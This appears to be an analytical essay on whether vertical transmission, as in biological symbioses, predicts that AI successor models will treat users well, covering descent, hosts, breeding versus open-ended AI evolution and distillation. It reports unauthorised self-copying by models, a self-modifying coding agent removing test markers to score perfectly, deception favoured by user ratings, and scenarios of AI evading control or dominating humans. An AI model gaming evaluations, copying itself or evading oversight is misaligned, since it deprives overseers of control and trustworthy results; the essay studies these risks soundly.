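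*Evolution of temperate pathogens* similarly argues that a hypothetical virus that could never reach another host would have to be harmless to survive, unless it also helped its host. Plasmids often spread both vertically and horizontally. *Vertical and horizontal gene transfer tradeoffs direct plasmid fitness* describes how high rates of horizontal transfer can sustain plasmids that slow their hosts' growth. Still, a plasmid that spreads horizontally may help its new host, for instance by carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance. Billane, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Why do plasmids manipulate the expression of bacterial phenotypes?*, argue that many of the changes plasmids cause in bacteria may be adaptations of the plasmid, and some of these changes make the host cell more competitive.

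Whether teaching counts as vertical also depends on which unit one follows. A pupil is not made from a teacher, but the pupil's version of an idea descends from the teacher's. Researchers already switch between such units. *African harps as units of cultural evolution* calls transmission vertical when it runs from an ancestral harp to its descendants. *Cultural transmission of traditional songs in the Ryukyu Archipelago* explains that in studies of whole populations, "vertical" means that a daughter population inherits the traits of the population it split from. Individuals in that population may still have learned their songs from neighbours.

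Oblique transmission can spread traits that lead people to have fewer children. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's example was nineteenth-century Italy, where the average number of children per woman fell from about five to two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, if daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, natural selection would have kept large families common, because women who wanted many children would have had more daughters to teach. Learning from others could reverse this only if women were inclined to take up the preference for small families even when few people they knew held it. If they had simply adopted the most common preference around them, large families would still have remained common.

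The biological prediction therefore takes the same form for ideas, since an idea that spreads outside families can spread even if the people who hold it have no children. But the harm this prediction allows is to biological fitness. Having two children instead of five lowers a woman's fitness but may well improve her life. Learners can also protect themselves by choosing whom to copy. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson argue that copying prestigious people is useful on average, since it is easier to see who has succeeded than to work out how. This resembles partner choice and has the same weakness, because learners can select only for what they can see.

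A new model version differs from both cases because it reaches people who are already users, and none of them gets it by being another user's offspring. The company sends the same version to a user whose business has doubled and to one whose business has failed. *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* includes this one-to-many pattern, which *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* illustrates with a teacher and pupils. In the symbiosis sense, the nearest match is uptake from a common source, as when squid take bacteria from the sea. The company could have a reason to make the model helpful, because it may lose customers if the new version serves them badly. That reason would be just as strong if the company had built the new version from scratch.

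Even a new version of a model counts as vertical by descent only under some conditions. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a problem for businesses that have adapted a model to their own field. When the developer releases a new model, the capabilities and behaviours these businesses added do not carry over automatically, and they may have to build them again. Two versions with the same product name may therefore have less in common than one would expect.

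The last row of the table comes from Rainey (2023), *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. Rainey imagines a rule under which parents must copy the contents of their AI devices, including algorithms shaped by years of use, to the devices they give their children. Families whose AI helped them have more surviving children would then leave more copies of that AI. Rainey expects continued selection to tie human and AI reproduction together and make each partner more dependent on the other. Parents already do something similar when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions, but Rainey doubts that what passes between generations could ever be free of outside influence. A company that updated every family's device at once would add a horizontal route much faster than human reproduction.

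### What descent can and cannot show

"Vertical" can describe a model's descent from an earlier model or a symbiont's spread through its hosts' reproduction. The biological prediction that vertical transmission favours symbionts that treat their hosts well concerns the second meaning. It therefore doesn't imply that model B will treat its users well because B descends from model A. Every flu virus descends from another flu virus, and influenza still harms its hosts.

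Common descent could give AI systems a reason to cooperate with one another, but in the model by Leeks and colleagues, relatedness only multiplies what symbionts gain from a healthier host. If symbionts would leave the same number of copies whatever happened to the host, that gain is zero, and even clones have no reason to help.

A defender of the argument can reply that descent still matters, because successors may inherit an older model's good behaviour whether it came from selection or careful design. This is partly right. Natural selection itself requires offspring to resemble their parents, and there is evidence that models resemble theirs, though it concerns traits such as performance and licence rather than dispositions. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) argues that a model's lineage helps to predict its performance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers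 two million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, found that parent and child models often have the same licence, language and task. When one of these traits changed, it tended to change in the same direction across many pairs.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested directly whether a disposition passes from one generation of models to the next. They trained copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to prefer owls, and had each copy continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, had it produce more numbers, and repeated the process for ten generations. The first models named owls every time they were asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in the next generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, whereas the original model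 never named owls in 300 answers.

The preference could also persist without appearing in the models' answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions that precede a user's question, the tenth-generation models stopped naming owls, but their internal activity still leaned in the direction associated with the preference. The experiment tested one harmless trait in three lineages. The researchers had picked two of these because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. Ten generations were too few to show whether the preference would eventually vanish.

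Inheritance through outputs may preserve rare dispositions less well. In Gilestro's model, a behaviour with frequency p appears at least once in a batch of m real training examples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). The same formula applies to an older model's outputs. If a behaviour turns up once in 10,000 outputs, a batch of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of containing it. Caution that the older model shows only in unusual situations could therefore be missing from the successor's training data.

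The reply works equally well for bad dispositions. Descent preserves the traits that make influenza harmful as well as those that make *Buchnera* useful to aphids. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) treats the evaluation of candidate models as the counterpart of differences in reproductive success, and an evaluation can favour flattery if the people giving the scores enjoy it. If model A flatters its users, its developer has good reason to check B for flattery, and if A is honest, the developer has some reason to expect B to be honest. Both expectations rest on how A behaved and would hold even if none of A's users ever used B.

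## Who the host is, and what counts as its offspring

An aphid has young, so biologists can ask whether it passes *Buchnera* to them. The same question makes sense for an AI only if its host also reproduces. The host could be a person or family that uses the AI, a firm that deploys it, the company that develops it, or humanity as a whole. In each case, we have to ask what the host's offspring would be and whether they would get the AI from the host.

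### A person or a family

People reproduce, but their children do not automatically inherit their AI. Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, imagines a rule that would change that by requiring parents to copy the contents of their AI devices to their children's. The rule is based on ecological scaffolding. Natural selection works on things that vary, leave different numbers of offspring and resemble their parents. Two partners living side by side may not meet these conditions as a pair. A scaffold is something in their surroundings that makes the pair, or a larger group, meet them.

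Rainey's simplest example is a pond with reeds spaced apart. Bacteria form a mat around each reed, and the mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks. Cells from another mat then settle on the vacant reed. The bacteria have no evolved way of reproducing as a mat, but mats now have offspring, because the gaps between reeds keep them separate and each new mat descends from an old one. Mats that last longer have more chances to found others, so cells that grow slowly but make more of the glue that holds the mat together can become more common in the long run.

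Rainey also reports an experiment with two partners, red and green bacteria that differed only in the fluorescent protein they made. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of each. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they picked the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mix, both colours survived, because selection among communities outweighed the green bacteria's advantage within them.

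In the family case, the rule about devices plays the same role as the reeds. People already vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. The algorithms on their devices also vary, because each adapts to its user, but they do not reproduce. Under the rule, each person-device pair would produce offspring pairs that resembled it. Selection would then act on the pair as a unit, for instance against pairs in which the assistant kept its user too busy to have children. At first, the device would depend on people, but people could still manage without it.

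Rainey leaves open whether children should inherit an AI from one parent or both. One may work better, judging by mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If children got mitochondria from both parents, the two sets could conflict and harmful mutations could spread. But as with *Wolbachia*, an AI that passed only from mothers to children would gain nothing from the children of sons.

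Rainey also worries that a state or a religious group could use the copying step to insert algorithms that serve its own aims.

Rainey calls such a transition imminently realisable. That may be true of the rule, which a government could impose quickly, but selection among families would be slow. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, and 35 human generations of 25 years each would take almost nine centuries.

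An AI could also depend on one person without passing to that person's children. *Eigenism* (2026) imagines AIs so closely bonded to particular companions that these people become irreplaceable carriers of the AIs' identities, and it expects the AIs to defend them for that reason. Such an AI would benefit from its companion's survival but not from the companion's having children, so its transmission would not be vertical. One participant in *persona parasitology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks whether people end up with more grandchildren for having a helpful AI friend. The number of grandchildren would be the right measure of fitness for a family host, but it would affect the AI's spread only if the grandchildren inherited the AI.

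### Inherited tools and language

Parents have always passed on tools and language, but we don't call a hammer a symbiont. Rainey accepts much of the comparison between hammers and AI, since hammers can also affect survival, their designs change over generations, and people come to depend on them. But Rainey argues that a hammer hardly responds to its user, whereas an AI can learn from a person and immediately prompt that person to act, so people and AI could adapt to each other much faster.

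Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, argues that tools, language and customs usually remain embedded in the human population. They change how people live, and so which people leave more children, without creating a new unit of selection. For example, a dam that outlasts its builders is part of their descendants' environment. Rainey says inherited AI would be different because a stable rule would pass on the association between person and AI.

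This argument works better for dams than for language. Children reliably learn their parents' language, and it becomes an essential part of how they think, so reliable transmission doesn't distinguish AI from language. The point about speed still applies, since a language doesn't adjust to one speaker overnight, but this is a difference of degree.

### AI that persists, replicates or passes to children

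The family case is one of three routes in Rainey's 2026 paper by which people and AI might come to evolve together. Rainey calls such transitions autogenic because a lineage produces its new partner itself, as people produce AI, instead of merging with an outsider.

On the first route, AI lineages replicate, vary and evolve independently before forming partnerships with people. These partnerships would resemble those between microbes that once lived separately, and conflicts of interest would have to be managed through sanctions or partner choice. On the second, children inherit AI as part of their development, as under the family rule. On the third, AI persists and shapes human evolution without reproducing.

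Rainey puts current language models mainly in this last group, which the paper calls "persistence without descent". Developers repeatedly retrain and update the models, partly on information from users, and keep the improvements. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on changes they acquired during their lives. The models persist as a kind of infrastructure and do not reproduce independently.

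Developers copy a model's weights onto many machines and train new models from old ones. This could count as reproduction even though the model doesn't copy itself, since viruses also need a cell to copy them. But it would only show that models descend from other models, not that they pass from human parents to their children. If AI persists as infrastructure, children encounter it much as they encounter roads.

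Rainey discusses a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Human reproduction would then depend on AI, but the human and the AI would still not reproduce as a unit.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg had described a persistent system of this kind in 2025. In the passage reprinted in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), they imagine an AI that is spread through the world's institutions and can't replicate, but learns from people and influences them. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) explains that in their scenario people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

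Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that a human–AI pair could become a unit of selection without becoming a single mind, or a single mind without becoming a unit of selection. Shi classes most current AI use as a tool or a support for thinking, and finds no established case in which a person and an AI share one lasting, revisable record of events. Rainey's claims are also conditional. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey's 2026 paper sets out the conditions under which biologists could recognise a transition, and does not predict that one will happen.

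### A firm

Firms vary and compete but seldom reproduce. A successful firm usually hires more people and remains one firm. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt attributes this to the expense of training people and transferring an organisation's structure.

Rainey (2026) suggests that AI could make firms easier to copy. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in portable AI, people could copy that AI into a new setting and recruit staff around it. The new firm would resemble the old one. Market competition could then favour the combinations of business and AI that most reliably produced others like themselves.

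Schönfeldt develops this into a type of organisation in which people and AI agents work as colleagues and the agents learn from the staff. To found an offspring firm, someone copies the agents, then hires and trains people wherever the work still needs them. A firm that fails to acquire enough resources leaves no offspring. Schönfeldt thinks political and religious organisations might develop in the same way. The analysis is theoretical and its results are preliminary, so it shows only how firms might reproduce.

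Suppose a repair company's agents have learned to schedule jobs and train mechanics, and its owners use copies of them to start an independent company in another city. This is vertical transmission with the firm as host, because the agents spread only if the first company does well enough to found a second. If both companies had instead bought the agents from the same software supplier, the transmission would be horizontal. It would also be horizontal if the repair company sold its agents to unrelated firms. The agents could then spread even if they had done the repair company little good.

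Competition between firms also matters only if the boundaries between them are fairly strong. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models two kinds of AI user, those who take suggestions but do most of the work themselves and those who leave most of it to the AI. Users who leave most of the work to the AI win when individuals compete, even though they reduce the variety of ideas more. Users who do most of the work themselves preserve variety, which helps their group, and they can win when groups compete and have strong boundaries. The model covers people's habits, not the AI's, but the need for strong boundaries probably applies to AI systems too. If staff and agents move freely between firms, the firms become more alike, and competition has fewer differences to act on.

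Even if an AI were inherited strictly from firm to firm, its success would depend on the firm's success, not the staff's. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow routines that the AI mediates. An AI could spread by making its firm profitable at the expense of employees or customers.

### The developer

The developer may seem the most natural host because it houses the AI, supplies it with computing power and decides when to train a successor. If the developer trains model B from model A, B is A's offspring in the descent sense, but that doesn't establish whether B is also the developer's offspring.

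The company that now sells B has the same owners and largely the same staff as before, so in most respects the developer has only grown or renewed itself. *Buchnera* likewise multiplies inside a growing aphid without reaching a new host. A developer's offspring would be other developers, such as a division that becomes independent or a company founded by former staff. The transmission would be vertical if the new company took the model with it. Former staff who trained a new model from scratch would bring their ideas about training, but not the model itself.

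One could instead count each product as an offspring. Products meet Rainey's conditions at least partly, because they vary and a company can drop those that fail and build the next from those that succeed. But an AI product consists largely of the AI, so the same thing would be both host and symbiont. Every successor would then count as vertical simply because it had a predecessor, which is the same as the descent sense.

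A developer's survival can still matter to its AI, even though the developer never reproduces. In the model by Leeks and colleagues, symbionts gain from their host's survival as well as its fecundity. Similarly, an AI model that runs only on its developer's machines may disappear if the developer goes bankrupt. It therefore depends on the developer, whose interests may differ from those of the AI's users.

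### Humanity as a whole

Human societies differ, and one may expand and replace another. Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. But societies do not leave offspring societies the way beehives leave new colonies. A government could in principle sort people into closed groups, forbid migration and split the groups that did best, but Rainey thinks such a system would last only under constant enforcement.

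Some researchers are more willing to treat groups as units. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that closed human groups, each with its own culture, became a higher-level unit, which they call a "sociont", more than half a million years ago. Even if they are right about early tribes, an AI service sold worldwide crosses the boundaries that would have kept such groups apart.

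Humanity as a whole fits worse still. It has no offspring populations, and no other humanity exists for it to outcompete. The equation from Leeks and colleagues shows why this matters. Its survival and fecundity brackets, s(x_g)/s(x̄) and f(x_g)/f(x̄), compare the symbionts' present host with the average host. If there is only one host, it is the average host, so both brackets equal 1 and the equation shrinks to:

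W = (1 − xᵢ)/(1 − x_g)

Only competition between symbionts inside the host is left. A symbiont that gives the host less always outcompetes neighbours that give more, even if all of them would die with the host.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about AI. If one AI lineage makes humanity larger or more capable, its competitors may benefit just as much. Suppose two lineages start with 100 copies each. The unhelpful one grows to 200 copies, while the helpful one uses some of its resources to help people and grows to 180. If a more prosperous humanity then runs 50 percent more copies of both, the totals are 300 and 270, and the helpful lineage's share is still 47 percent. In Lo and Zhao's model, helping gives a lineage an advantage only when people direct their own help towards the lineages that helped them, for instance by restoring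 those first after a failure, which is closer to partner choice than to vertical transmission.

Treating humanity as one host also hides differences among people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI that needs something people supply. If several identical groups can supply it, they undercut one another until none gains from the bargain. A small group that controls an essential input, such as computer chips, can remain well off while everyone else does worse. An AI could therefore depend heavily on some people and have no reason to help the rest.

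### What the symbiont is

Even once we choose a host, "the AI" can mean several things. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, reports that Douglas and colleagues distinguish six possible boundaries for it: the weights, a single running instance, a collective of instances, a lineage, a character, and the whole system with its surrounding software. They tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so changes their behaviour. Loi notes that a boundary is not the true one just because a model adopts it.

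Copying an AI raises the same difficulty. As *How to Count AIs* (2026) explains, someone who copies an agent may copy just the weights, the weights and instructions, or the entire conversation so far. An agent may also keep running while its developer replaces its weights and changes its instructions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours the view that the individual is the model as it runs in one conversation. That may be a good answer to what might have a mind, but an individual that ends with the conversation makes a poor symbiont, because little of it reaches another host.

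Three choices of symbiont are more useful for studying transmission: the weights, a model family (the successive models that a developer builds from one another), and a persona (a recognisable character that a system presents). The table shows what persists under each choice.

| Event | Weights | Model family | Persona |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company runs the same model on more machines | More copies | More copies | More copies, if the instructions that shape it go too |
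| A developer retires a model and trains a successor from it with a different manner | End, unless someone keeps a copy | Continues | Ends |
| A user moves a persona's instructions and memories to another company's model | Do not move | Does not move | May continue |
| Parents copy their assistant's memories to a child's device, which runs the same company's model | Come from the company | Comes from the company | Passes from parent to child |

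The last row is close to what families could do today. The transmission is vertical if the symbiont is the persona that the parents' use has shaped, but not if it is the weights, because the company would have supplied the same model to any child. Under Rainey's rule, transmission of the weights would be vertical only if they changed with the parents' use and the child could not get the same ones elsewhere.

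A persona is the hardest of the three to track. Loi argues that a character can be separated from whatever carries it, since another model or a human parodist can imitate Claude, Anthropic's model, and Claude can follow instructions to write quite differently. If a persona spreads as text, its hosts could include both the models that adopt it and the people who use them.

*persona parasitology* adds that a persona's intentions may not match what makes it spread. A persona that sincerely wants to coexist peacefully with people could still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting them. A persona's reports about its aims are therefore weak evidence of what its route of transmission has favoured.

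### Which partner ends up in control

In all these cases, people or their organisations are the hosts, but that might change. Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the partner that begins a transition need not end up in charge. The cells of animals and plants arose from a union of two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. People might likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a combined human–AI individual. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the combined individual regardless of where its parts came from.

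The precedent supports only part of this warning. It shows that partners with a shared fate can become very unequal, but on the usual account the archaeon was the host and kept control. For people to become the mitochondria, AI would have to take over the coordination of human reproduction and development. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg take the possibility seriously. Hochberg is fairly calm about it. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's account, he observes that in many past transitions the parts lost autonomy but more complex and stable forms of organisation emerged. However, the parts may benefit little from the stability of the whole.

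Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last for one of two reasons. The first is that the stronger partner still needs the weaker one. When that need ends, the weaker partner can be lost. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's work, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The second is that the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. People whose reproduction was controlled in this way could be numerous and still have little say over their lives. An AI that spread under Rainey's family rule would gain whenever its users had more children, whether or not the users wanted them.

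## Whether selection acts on AI dispositions

Natural selection is the reason to expect inherited symbionts to treat their hosts well. If AI dispositions arise and spread in some other way, their route of transmission may not help us predict how an AI will treat people.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, start from the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions that Rainey also uses: variation, inheritance, and differences in survival and reproduction. None of these requires genes or living things, so AI systems could in principle meet them.

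### The three conditions in AI development

To look for variation, we first have to decide what the population is. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single model's weights to reduce the error between its outputs and a target. No other versions compete with it, so *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a training run as development, like the growth of one organism. It looks for selection among finished models, which people copy, modify, use to train successors or abandon.

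Finished models differ because companies train them on different data and reward different answers, but copying a model exactly adds no new differences. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) holds that modern AI naturally lacks heritable variation, since a single large model does not generate any. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a model that spreads by copying its weight file cannot evolve. People could still keep some existing models and drop others.

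Hintze also tested imperfect reproduction, using very small language models that had to reproduce from memory the text used to build their offspring. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of 20 offspring were exact copies of the parent. The others all had fatal errors, because almost any random change breaks a program. Hintze then added passages with no function. A harmless error appeared in one of them, and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited it. Language models can therefore pass on random mutations, but companies do not make their products this way.

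Most new variation in commercial AI comes from people looking for improvements. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or changed part of a model's design. Removing a major component improved performance in 13 percent of cases, whereas 1 to 6 percent of mutations were beneficial in the organisms Spiro used for comparison. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers testing changes they think might help. The 13 percent figure is uncertain because all the improvements came from the 795 experiments that a language model had extracted from papers, and none from the 140 collected by hand. The experiments also measured performance rather than dispositions.

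Inheritance is easier to find, since a copy of the weights inherits everything stored in them, and a successor can inherit a disposition through training, as happened with the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' experiment. However, developers also borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes replace a design wholesale. Boudry and Friederich argue that this mixes the lines of descent and weakens natural selection, which works best when offspring inherit their traits from a few parents and differ from them only slightly.

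Models also persist to different degrees. A company may run one on thousands of machines, retire another and build its next product from a third, depending on test scores, running costs and sales. Selection acts on a disposition only if it affects results like these. In Hintze's experiments, the parts of the inherited text under selection adapted, and the rest drifted. Similarly, a habit of ending every answer with a question might become common because users like it, or because it belongs to a model that happens to write good code. In the second case, its spread would not be evidence that it helped anyone.

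### Breeder and ecosystem conditions

AI development thus meets Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this should worry us. In Boudry and Friederich's account of his argument, natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that those circumstances will hold for advanced AI. He also expects competition to push companies to give their systems more autonomy, which would leave people with less influence over which systems spread.

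In *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two settings in which AI might evolve. In "breeder" conditions, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In "ecosystem" conditions, success depends on whatever lets a system persist in an open environment, and human control erodes. They warn that ecosystem conditions reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One of their examples is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry notes that such worlds have produced parasites and even parasites of parasites, although nobody selected for them.

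Müller and colleagues fear that breeding AI could itself lead to ecosystem conditions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the history of farming does not reassure them, because farmers selected animals for traits that did not affect human control over the animals' reproduction. AI developers instead select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape. Any imperfect attempt at control would also favour systems that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

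Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. This shows that greater ability does not always weaken control. But skill at chess does not help a program escape, whereas skill at writing code or persuading people might, so the example does not cover the abilities that worry Müller and colleagues most.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorisation. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but it could allow models to reproduce outside human control. Even then, exact copies would supply no new variation, so evolution could continue only if something else changed and was passed on, such as the copies'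 memories or further training.

The boundary between breeding and an ecosystem is not obvious. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can act on it.

### Design and domestication

A blunter objection is that we don't need evolution to explain how AI systems behave. Gradient descent shapes a model directly, by adjusting it toward good predictions or approved answers, and the only things resembling birth and death are copying and deleting files. On this view, we should predict the next model's behavior from what its developer wants.

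Popular models bring in money, and their developers are likely to use similar data and methods for the next ones, so popular traits tend to persist. Gradient descent explains how a model acquired a trait, and the model's popularity may explain why its successors still have it, so the two explanations are compatible.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. They compare current AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Many dogs are meek and obedient because breeders chose parents with those traits and killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The dogs met Lewontin's conditions, since they varied, inherited their temperaments and reproduced at different rates, yet they became the opposite of selfish. Boudry thinks that companies, regulators and customers are putting similar pressure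 on AI, sometimes to the point of making it sycophantic.

Domestication in this sense doesn't guarantee safety. As Boudry and Friederich put it, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI to kill efficiently while keeping full control over which systems it copied.

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify their own code. Boudry says Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards ecosystem conditions. He replies that it is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

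Boudry quotes Müller and colleagues' objection that open-weight models are cheap to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a platform might later select for engagement or for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan, and that breeders with different aims would push AI toward different traits. He says a platform that selects for engagement is still a breeder, even if it does harm, as tobacco companies did when they designed cigarettes to be addictive.

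This reply preserves the distinction between breeding and blind evolution, but someone who cannot stop talking to a chatbot is no better off because a company, rather than an ecosystem, selected for that effect.

Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like best. A company that keeps whichever model users return to most often could likewise make its products more addictive without intending to.

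Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it appears to deceive, because its future propagation does not depend on whether anyone believes it. A moth whose wings fool predators, by contrast, leaves more offspring. But developers can create such a dependence by using user ratings to choose between models. If users rate a confident falsehood above an honest "I don't know", misleading answers would help a model persist, and the model, like the moth, would not need to intend to deceive.

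Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select against deception that they notice. For deception to evolve gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last without provoking an effective response, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that. Their argument is strongest for failures that developers can detect and want to correct, and weaker for a habit that improves ratings and sales.

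### When later generations inherit what earlier ones learned

So far, selection has meant choosing among existing variants. AI systems can also pass on what they learn, which is why Rainey compared the retraining of language models to Lamarckian inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, compares Darwinian and Lamarckian change with a third kind, agent-directed change.

In the model, individuals choose between two actions. The first succeeds with probability *p*, and the second succeeds whenever the first fails. Only individuals that choose the successful action have offspring. A lineage that always chose the same action would eventually die out, and the fastest-growing lineage is one in which a share *p* of the members choose the first action. If a share *f* choose it instead, the lineage's expected growth, measured in logarithms, falls short of the best possible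 by:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Suppose *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage already suited to the new conditions, while the rest still choose the first action 40 percent of the time. Their R is 0.081, so the rare lineage grows about 8 percent per generation relative to them. The table shows the average time the whole population takes to eliminate 99 percent of its growth shortfall.

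| Kind of change | What happens in the model | Counterpart in AI | Generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | Behaviours stay fixed, and the better-suited lineage becomes more common | Developers select among existing models | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of its remaining gap each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement | A successor inherits what an earlier model learned | 22 |
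| Agent-directed | Before learning, that lineage also tries a variant that closes up to half the gap | A system generates changes to itself, and an evaluator picks the best | 6.2 |

Darwinian change is slow mainly because the better-suited lineage starts out rare. With a growth advantage of 8 percent per generation, it takes about 114 generations to make up half the population. With Lamarckian learning, the other lineage has a tenth of its original gap left after 22 generations. Its growth shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so by then the shortfall is about 1 percent of its starting value.

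Learning also weakens selection, because the rare lineage loses its advantage as the other one improves. By the same equations, the rare lineage would typically grow from 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.5 in 10,000 before its share levelled off. The population adapts, but hardly any of this comes from one lineage replacing another.

This is a problem for the biological prediction, because the shared-fate explanation requires helpful lineages to replace unhelpful ones. If AI dispositions change mainly through inherited learning, the target of that learning may matter more than the route of transmission. The owl preference is a small example of Lamarckian inheritance, but it faded over generations, so AI systems do not necessarily pass on everything they learn.

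The model's figures depend on its assumption that learning always moves towards the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, in which case the learning lineage settles on the wrong behaviour and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. Something similar happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent scored perfectly by removing the markers that testers used to detect made-up tool use.

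In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the mistake, because the lineage with the best behaviour still grows faster. But if the evaluator aims for 0.55 instead of 0.6, that lineage's eventual advantage is only about 0.5 percent per generation, so starting from 1 in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. Under domestication, this slow correction may not happen at all, because the developer that sets the training target may also decide which models to keep. Lo and Zhao use a separate model of human–AI coevolution to study how such changes affect the number of humans.

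### Whose interests the breeder serves

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man selects only for his own good". A breeder may keep a trait that benefits neither the animal nor its eventual buyer. An AI's breeder is usually its developer, or whoever fine-tunes and distributes it. Most users are customers, so their interests affect which dispositions persist only as far as those interests affect the breeder's.

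Markets can align these interests. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But a plane crash is easy to notice and to trace to an airline. If an AI slowly erodes its users' ability to write or make decisions, they may not notice, or may not blame the product.

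Suppose a developer tests two AI tutors. One teaches a child fractions in 10 sessions, and the other takes 30. If the developer charges by the session, the slower tutor brings in three times as much per child, so the developer has a reason to build the next version from it. If parents compare exam results and switch to whichever tutor works best, the developer has a reason to build from the faster one. The next version descends from an existing tutor in both cases, but teaching well helps a tutor persist only in the second.

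## Successor training and distillation

When a developer builds a new AI tutor from an old one, the old tutor's habits can reach the new one through the old tutor's weights, text it wrote, the scores it gives the new tutor's answers, or public text about it. Developers often combine these channels, and they control some better than others.

### How a new model takes after an old one

A successor inherits the most from an older model when it is trained from that model's weights. It begins with every disposition stored in them, including any that nobody has noticed. The developer can't filter out flattery or caution, because the weights don't store either as a separate entry that could be deleted. It can only train the model further and test the result. Even then, a disposition that no longer shows in the model's behavior may still be present. Vo and colleagues, for example, detected a preference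 for owls inside models that no longer named owls.

A developer can avoid this channel by training new weights from scratch, though outsiders often can't tell whether it did. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies. This suggests that Opus 5 did not start from another released model's weights, but it doesn't show how much Opus 5 took from earlier models in other ways.

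Text is the second channel. The *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic's published account of how it trained and tested the model, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. Anthropic uses the same phrase for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. The phrase could cover older versions of Claude as well as unrelated models.

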